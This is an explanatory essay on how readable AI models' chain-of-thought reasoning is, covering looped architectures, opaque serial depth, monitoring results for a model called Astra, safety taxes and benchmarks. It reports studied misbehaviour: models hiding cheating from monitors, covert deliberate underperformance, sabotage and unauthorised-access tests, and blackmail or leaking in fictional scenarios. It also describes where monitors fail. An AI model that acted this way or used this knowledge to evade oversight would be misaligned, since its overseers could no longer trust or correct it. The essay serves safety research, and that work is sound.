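Here p is the probability the model assigned to each fragment that actually came next, and lower perplexity means better predictions. If the model assigned three such fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each fragment had been one of four equally likely options.

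Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing out their steps. This makes sense because people often leave out intermediate steps when they write. To predict the total at the bottom of a receipt, for example, a model has to add up the items before it produces the next token. draganover has collected further evidence of the link and wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

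The link between readability and perplexity is the best evidence that some loss of readability is a by-product of capability. Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, and much of a new model's improvement comes from doing this well. A developer could stop improving its pretraining, but that would hold back capability.

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability. This reverses part of the March result, in which more reinforcement learning went with much lower controllability. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of OpenAI's earlier models, and in September the company was still investigating why. It was fairly confident that it had not directly graded the model's reasoning to any significant extent. Developers avoid such grading because it can teach a model to hide its plans.

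Capability alone doesn't explain these scores. In October, Cheng noted that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still outscored every current model, and that weaker Gemini models also outscored OpenAI's. Something in Google's architecture, data or training presumably explains the difference. If so, once developers know what raises controllability, they may be able to keep it low without making their models less capable.

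OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Both measure what a model can do, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Astra's short chains of thought suggest that, at least in that model, the ability to work without written reasoning and the tendency to do so are changing together.

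### The dispute over architecture

Astra's architecture became controversial within days of its release. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki, who warned against a race into unmonitorability, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are.

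Much of the dispute concerns Astra's reported looped design, which is a kind of recurrent architecture. In a looped model, the number of layers the text effectively passes through is:

effective depth = fixed layers + number of loops × looped layers

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, normally runs its 48 layers four times, giving it an effective depth of 192 layers without extra parameters.

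Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more general measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). It is the length of the longest chain of computation that leaves no readable trace, counting only steps that have to happen one after another. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions, but if a computer adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs and so on, the longest chain is only 12 steps. The researchers want AI to have high serial depth, so that it can solve hard problems, but low opaque serial depth, so that it has to do much of the work in readable text.

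In an ordinary transformer, the opaque depth is roughly proportional to the number of layers, no matter how much the model writes. Looping the layers multiplies that depth by the number of loops. Some experimental designs would increase it far more by passing the network's internal state from each word to the next. With 100 layers and 10,000 words, a chain of computation could then pass through a million layers without being written down.

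Calculating opaque serial depth requires deciding what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) would count a model's text as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce material that people can understand. Developers must also not have added symbols or strings of numbers that don't come from this pretraining, or changed the model so that it uses ordinary words as a code for another kind of data.

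A company can apply these rules before it trains a model, so they are useful for deciding what to build. By this measure, open models' depth has grown slowly, mostly in line with their number of layers. However, the rules don't account for ordinary reinforcement learning. If that training turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, the gibberish would still count as readable. The measure also shows how much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows, and a better-trained model may use more of that capacity.

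An unusual architecture is not necessarily opaque. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a stretch of text over several passes, and concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency benefits of an ordinary chain of thought. A similar model might lose those benefits after a lot of reinforcement learning.

Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki's announcement that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This would rule out million-layer designs and mean that Astra has at most twice GPT-4's room for unwritten steps. In the simplified example of a 1,000-step calculation, doubling the depth from 100 layers to 200 reduces the number of intermediate results the model has to write from nine to four. That loss matters for supervisors, but it doesn't obviously explain a time horizon that grew more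 than eightfold.

But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so GPT-5.6 Sol is a more useful comparison. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, depth would have quadrupled from Sol to Astra, and Pachocki's statement would still be true. OpenAI said in September that it was "quite confident" architecture hadn't caused the rise in controllability. That statement didn't cover unwritten reasoning, and OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes improve it.

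Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping on two small Ouro models. In five of the eight tasks, they gave a model a question along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and had a monitor judge whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the guess. The score allows for questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway:

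score = share of correct answers where the monitor sees the guess used / share of correct answers due to the guess

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time without the guess and 80% of the time with it. Three-quarters of its correct answers with the guess are then due to the guess. If the monitor detects use of the guess in 60% of those correct answers, the score is 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8. Scores above 1 count as 1.

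The researchers ran the same models with four, six and eight loops. When they told the smaller model not to mention the guess, its scores fell on three tasks:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Changes in accuracy or reasoning length didn't fully explain these falls. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor.

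Extra loops can therefore make reasoning less readable, but they don't always. It is hard to infer much about Astra from this, because the models had only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and eight loops is double their default. The looped and ordinary models also differed in training data and methods, which could hide an effect of looping.

Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's change comes from its architecture, because its pretraining presumably improved as well. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests checking whether a new method improves unwritten reasoning more than its effect on overall capability would predict. Suppose that a 10-point gain in overall capability used to go with a doubling of the time horizon, and that Astra gained 10 points over Sol. Under the old trend, the time horizon would rise from 3.6 to 7.2 minutes.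 The remaining increase, a factor of 4.3, would need another explanation, such as architecture or contamination. Researchers would have to exclude looped models when fitting the old trend, because otherwise the trend would already include part of the effect they were trying to measure.

OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by disclosing the opaque serial depth of both Sol and Astra, counted in the same way and checked by outsiders. Better still, it could train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and publish their perplexity, time horizons and monitorability scores. If, at the same perplexity, the looped model reasoned much better without writing, then architecture would be a large part of why stronger models are harder to read, and developers could choose a different one. If the two models were alike, giving up loops would do little to make models easier to read.

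### Long tasks and combined monitors

Even a model that can solve maths problems that would take a person half an hour without writing out its reasoning must still write it out on longer tasks. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to work secretly on maths problems during a programming task. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve these problems, and a monitor that could see everything detected the secret work every time. The AI Security Institute also found that Astra had much less control over its reasoning over longer stretches.

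As a reader of the time-horizon estimate objected, an agent can reason silently as often as it likes during a long task. But in an ordinary transformer the depth limit applies to the whole task, and looping raises that limit without removing it. An agent can have many short unwritten thoughts, but a long chain of thoughts that depend on one another has to pass through text somewhere. That text may be in a command or an answer instead of the chain of thought, which is a good reason to monitor all three together.

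OpenAI does this for Astra. In several tests of sabotage and unauthorised access, monitors with the full record caught all or nearly all of the attempts, including many that a monitor reading only the reasoning had missed. But the best-performing monitors were looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's regular system sometimes gave a serious case too low a priority.

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to catch because the actions can look like honest mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect this if Astra did it covertly.

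Further training might restore some of what monitors have lost. In one of the models Bakker and Anwar improved, compression had made the reasoning uninformative, a problem similar to Astra's short chains of thought. But a model trained with their method could still reason without writing its reasoning down, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model as capable as Astra.

OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability in future models. It has said it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to new situations. As of September, it had not said where that limit was.

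## What supervisability costs and whether it can advance apart from capability

A developer that limits how much monitorability it will lose must also decide how much to spend to stay within that limit. The extra resources needed to make a system safer are called the safety tax. If expert review adds £20,000 to a £100,000 project to replace the refund code, the safety tax is 20%. The monitorability tax is one kind of safety tax. It is the extra computation needed to reach the same performance with a model that is easier to monitor.

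### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The term comes from OpenAI's December 2025 comparison of models of different sizes. A smaller model could often match a larger one by reasoning for longer, and it was easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes the result as "much higher monitorability at only a small capability hit".

A developer with extra computation could use it to let the large model reason for longer, which would raise its score, or to switch to the smaller model. The tax on switching is the extra computation needed to keep performance the same or, if the developer would have used that computation anyway, slightly lower performance than the large model would have reached with it.

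How much extra computation this takes depends on both models. As a rough guide, the computation for each token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so:

relative cost = (small model's parameters × its tokens) / (large model's parameters × its tokens)

OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a task in 500 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 5,000. The smaller model uses twice as much computation. Even if it produces tokens three times as fast, the customer waits a little over three times as long.

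The trade may also be unavailable to customers who need a large model's best performance. OpenAI's comparison starts from a large model at low reasoning effort, and there may be no smaller model that matches the large one at full effort. OpenAI also tested capability only on science, maths and programming, the subjects it had used in training, so the tax could be different on unfamiliar work. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* doubts that training smaller models to reason for longer will succeed, and proposes a design that adapts how much computation it uses, though the paper's results are preliminary.

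Bakker and Anwar measured a similar tradeoff within a single model. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to use shorter reasoning, which saves money, and had a judge rate that reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On graduate-level science questions, the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training for monitorability recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings.

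That is a modest sacrifice, but the repair worked less well on questions other than those used in training. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving.

OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions makes it easier to monitor. These questions use extra compute only when a supervisor asks them, so developers can avoid running longer reasoning on every task. OpenAI also found that letting a monitor reason for longer raised its accuracy faster when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers, so readable reasoning makes extra compute for the monitor more useful.

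### The frontier between safety and usefulness

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer's options as a frontier showing the most safety available at each level of usefulness. Research can move the frontier outwards, so that the developer gets more safety for the same loss of usefulness. Pressure on the developer can raise its safety budget, the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up, which moves its choice along the frontier.

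Suppose a developer expects 100 serious failures a year and will let safety measures slow its work by at most 10%. It has three options, whose effects add up:

| Measure | Slowdown | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning | 2% | 20 |
| Expert review of every change to payment code | 8% | 30 |
| A smaller model that reasons for longer | 15% | 40 |

The developer has room in its budget for the monitor and the expert review, which together prevent 50 failures. If research cut the slowdown from the smaller model to 8%, the developer could use that model with the monitor and prevent 60 failures within the same budget. If pressure from staff instead raised the budget to 25%, the developer could adopt all three measures and prevent 90.

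This model assumes that the developer chooses the measures that prevent the most harm for the resources they require. Redwood Research thinks this assumption is reasonable for a developer that shares safety advocates' concerns but has to hurry because of a competitor. The assumption can also hold when employees bargain for specific measures, since they know the company well enough to choose good ones and notice if it doesn't carry them out.

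This approach works badly when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous. Suppose a regulator requires a public report that slows work by 5% and prevents no failures. If the developer accepts a total slowdown of only 10%, it has room left only for the monitor, so it prevents 20 failures instead of 50 while appearing to take safety more seriously. Redwood Research therefore advises advocates to consider whether measures are politically feasible and whether outsiders can verify them, as well as how little they slow work.

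### Paying only where the stakes are high

A developer that pays a heavy tax on every action risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* argues that this objection loses most of its force if the developer reserves expensive treatment for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If f is the share of actions that get the treatment and m is how many times more expensive it makes them, then:

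increase in total cost = f × (m − 1)

Spending 100 times as much as usual on 0.1% of an AI system's actions raises the total cost by about 10%. Doing so for 1% of actions would nearly double it. The extra money could pay for many rounds of checking, or for a slower model built for transparency.

The developer has to know which actions to treat. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a detector flags 95% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The detector will flag 950 dangerous actions and 19,980 harmless ones. Treating every flagged action roughly triples the total cost and still leaves 50 dangerous actions untreated. A small false-alarm rate can therefore undo most of the savings.

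Developers can also design the work so that dangerous actions happen only in a few places. Companies already do this when they let only a few employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. In the refund system, one small program could be the only one allowed to send money, and the company could pay for very careful checks on that program and every payment request it receives. The agent could then write the rest of the code under ordinary supervision.

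But some risks are spread across many actions. An agent could damage a research project through hundreds of small choices that each look reasonable. A developer that can't identify or confine the risky actions has to either apply the expensive treatment everywhere, which would make the whole system 100 times as expensive, or settle for cheaper protection. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* acknowledges that risk could be spread too widely for its proposal to work, though it doesn't expect this. That expectation seems better founded for payments and database access than for research.

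### Four test cases

If supervision could advance only alongside capability, funding it separately would achieve little. Pachocki says the two have been closely intertwined, while Transluce hopes to decouple them by training narrow assistants. They may mean different kinds of dependence. Supervision research may need capable models, and it may also make models more capable. The first kind matters less to someone who wants supervision to catch up with capability, because capable models already exist.

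Human feedback fits Pachocki's account, since it gave people a way to correct models and also made the models much more useful. Higher human ratings don't necessarily mean a model is easier to supervise, because people also prefer more capable models.

Step-level rewards let a supervisor correct the step where a solution goes wrong, and they also improve accuracy in maths. A developer that used them only to raise test scores would make its model more capable, but might not get better at judging the model's other work.

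Readable reasoning started as a by-product of a large gain in capability, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a weak and variable relationship between how well models performed and how monitorable they were. For a small DeepSeek model, the two rose together in maths but often moved in opposite directions in other fields. For a Qwen model, they moved in opposite directions in maths and together in programming. Training the DeepSeek model on instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks.

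Training choices also affect monitorability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to the known causes of unreadable reasoning, so a developer could lose monitorability through a mistake unrelated to making a model smarter.

Bakker and Anwar provide the best evidence that readability can improve separately from capability. They started with a programming model that had learned to hide its cheating, so that a monitor caught only 1.4% of it. After their training, the monitor caught 37%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions, and the model wrote more correct programs than any other version they compared. Longer reasoning alone was not enough. When they rewarded the model simply for reasoning at greater length, its chains of thought were about as long as those from their own training, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of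 the cheating.

The method had to limit how much the model's behaviour could change. Without that limit, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating, but it also wrongly flagged 20% of honest solutions, and the model wrote far fewer correct programs. So supervisability can advance separately from capability, but a developer that pushes too hard for readability can still make the model less capable.

*Astra is hard to monitor* gives a much more pessimistic view of frontier models, and predicts that monitoring the chain of thought will probably never be easier than it is now. Bakker and Anwar's results don't refute this, because they come from far weaker models than Astra.

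Transluce's small model for describing neurons outperformed the much larger GPT-4 at that task, and is the clearest case of supervision advancing apart from capability. Transluce started from a pretrained language model, so it still relied on earlier progress, but it got a better supervisor without anyone having to build a stronger general model.

### How far safety benchmarks track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., July 2024) tested whether popular measures of safety mostly measure capability. If they do, a company could train a larger model, get higher scores on these measures and advertise the result as safety progress. The paper calls this safetywashing.

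The researchers gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard benchmarks, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model. The correlation between two rankings can range from −100%, when one is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are identical.

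| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
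| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity (WMDP) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. They singled out scalable oversight, because researchers often test its methods on QuALITY and GPQA. They considered many of these methods repackaged ways to get better answers to maths and other questions.

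That criticism is fair when a paper reports only that a model's answers improved. But a question set can measure capability and still be useful for studying supervision. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers can keep the same model and measure how much closer a method brings non-experts to the judgement of experts. A more capable model would not automatically narrow that gap, and might widen it by giving wrong answers more persuasively. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often stopped holding the model constant once a benchmark became popular. Their study also left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their results don't show whether transparency improves with capability.

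Their analysis of calibration shows how much depends on the choice of score. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, which helps a supervisor decide which answers to check. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. For a model that always states confidence c and is right with probability p, the version that looks only at its chosen answer is:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p × (1 − p)

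The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to each answer. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to each answer. It is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.10. In language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Using only the calibration part of the formula reduced the correlation to 20.1%.

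Later studies have also found that the answer depends on what a benchmark measures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of agents' work are unsafe, which is close to a supervisor's job. Models with more general knowledge were better at this overall (a correlation of 0.71), but their ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge. More capable judges seem to catch more dangerous behaviour without reliably raising fewer false alarms.

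R-Judge's headline score could hide this. It combines the share of unsafe records a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that labels every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid results.

The same researchers found that more knowledgeable models completed more tasks but were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. They ran each model only once per benchmark, and some apparent patterns vanished when they added more models. For example, among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, but among 18 there was almost no relationship.

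*PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general quality with their tendency towards dangerous behaviour when they act as agents. The correlation between quality and safety was about 0.10, so one explained only about 1% of the variation in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the most prone to dangerous behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which was rated similarly for quality, was much less prone to it. Developers can evidently change a model's behaviour without changing its general capability by much, though this doesn't show that they can also make it easier to supervise.

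### When better supervision leads to stronger models

Supervision research can also widen the gap between what models can do and what people can supervise. A method that lets people give reliable feedback on work they couldn't previously judge also lets a developer train models on that work. The developer may then build a model too capable for people to monitor, even with the new method.

Google DeepMind's debate experiment is an early example of supervision research also improving capability. A weaker judge gave useful feedback, which is a success for supervision, but the model trained on that feedback also got better at maths. A company could use the same method just to build better products.

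A new supervision method can widen the gap between what a model can do and what reviewers can judge if it improves the model more than the reviewers. Suppose reviewers can reliably judge tasks that take an expert up to ten hours, and the model can do tasks that take 15. A new method lets reviewers judge 20-hour tasks, but training with that method lets the model do 40-hour tasks. Reviewers can now judge tasks twice as long as before, but the gap has grown from five hours to 20. If the developer had used the method only to audit the existing model, reviewers could have judged every task it can do.

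Capability research can occasionally help safety in return. Redwood Research points out that a developer that shares advocates' concerns may spend more on safety once it has a comfortable lead. But Redwood expects this effect to be weak, because advances spread to rivals through products, conversations, new hires and hacking.

### Research that favours supervision

Work on measuring monitorability is probably the safest, because developers can use tests to detect a problem without making the model more capable. To check whether its tests would detect such problems, OpenAI deliberately damaged the reasoning of two small models. It rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. That model's chain of thought shrank drastically and eventually contained little more than filler words such as "Weasel", and the tests clearly showed the loss. OpenAI penalised the other model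 for mentioning three specific topics, and only one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline, which was small. A developer with a narrower set of tests could easily have missed it.

Training for monitorability also looks promising, because Bakker and Anwar measured gains for the monitor while checking that the model's performance held up. It is less clear whether research on step-level rewards, debate and learning from weak labels helps supervision more than capability. These methods might be essential for supervising stronger models, but so far their main result has often been better answers from the trained model. Papers on them should also report how they affect the supervisor. Researchers could train copies of one model with and without a new method, then measure how many planted faults supervisors find in each copy's work and how difficult a task each copy can complete.

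Governments could also pay for capabilities that help people manage AI. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limiting the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while speeding up helpful ones with grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments. Its examples include AI for forecasting and policy advice, and oversight assistants seem to fit too. Forethought warns that third parties might retrain a permitted model to give it prohibited capabilities.

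The developer of an oversight assistant might itself create an ability that speeds up AI research. If Transluce's planned general assistant learned to predict the results of machine-learning experiments well, it could also help a company identify which experiments would produce a stronger model. Developers should therefore test whether even a narrow assistant speeds up AI research, and restrict access if it does.
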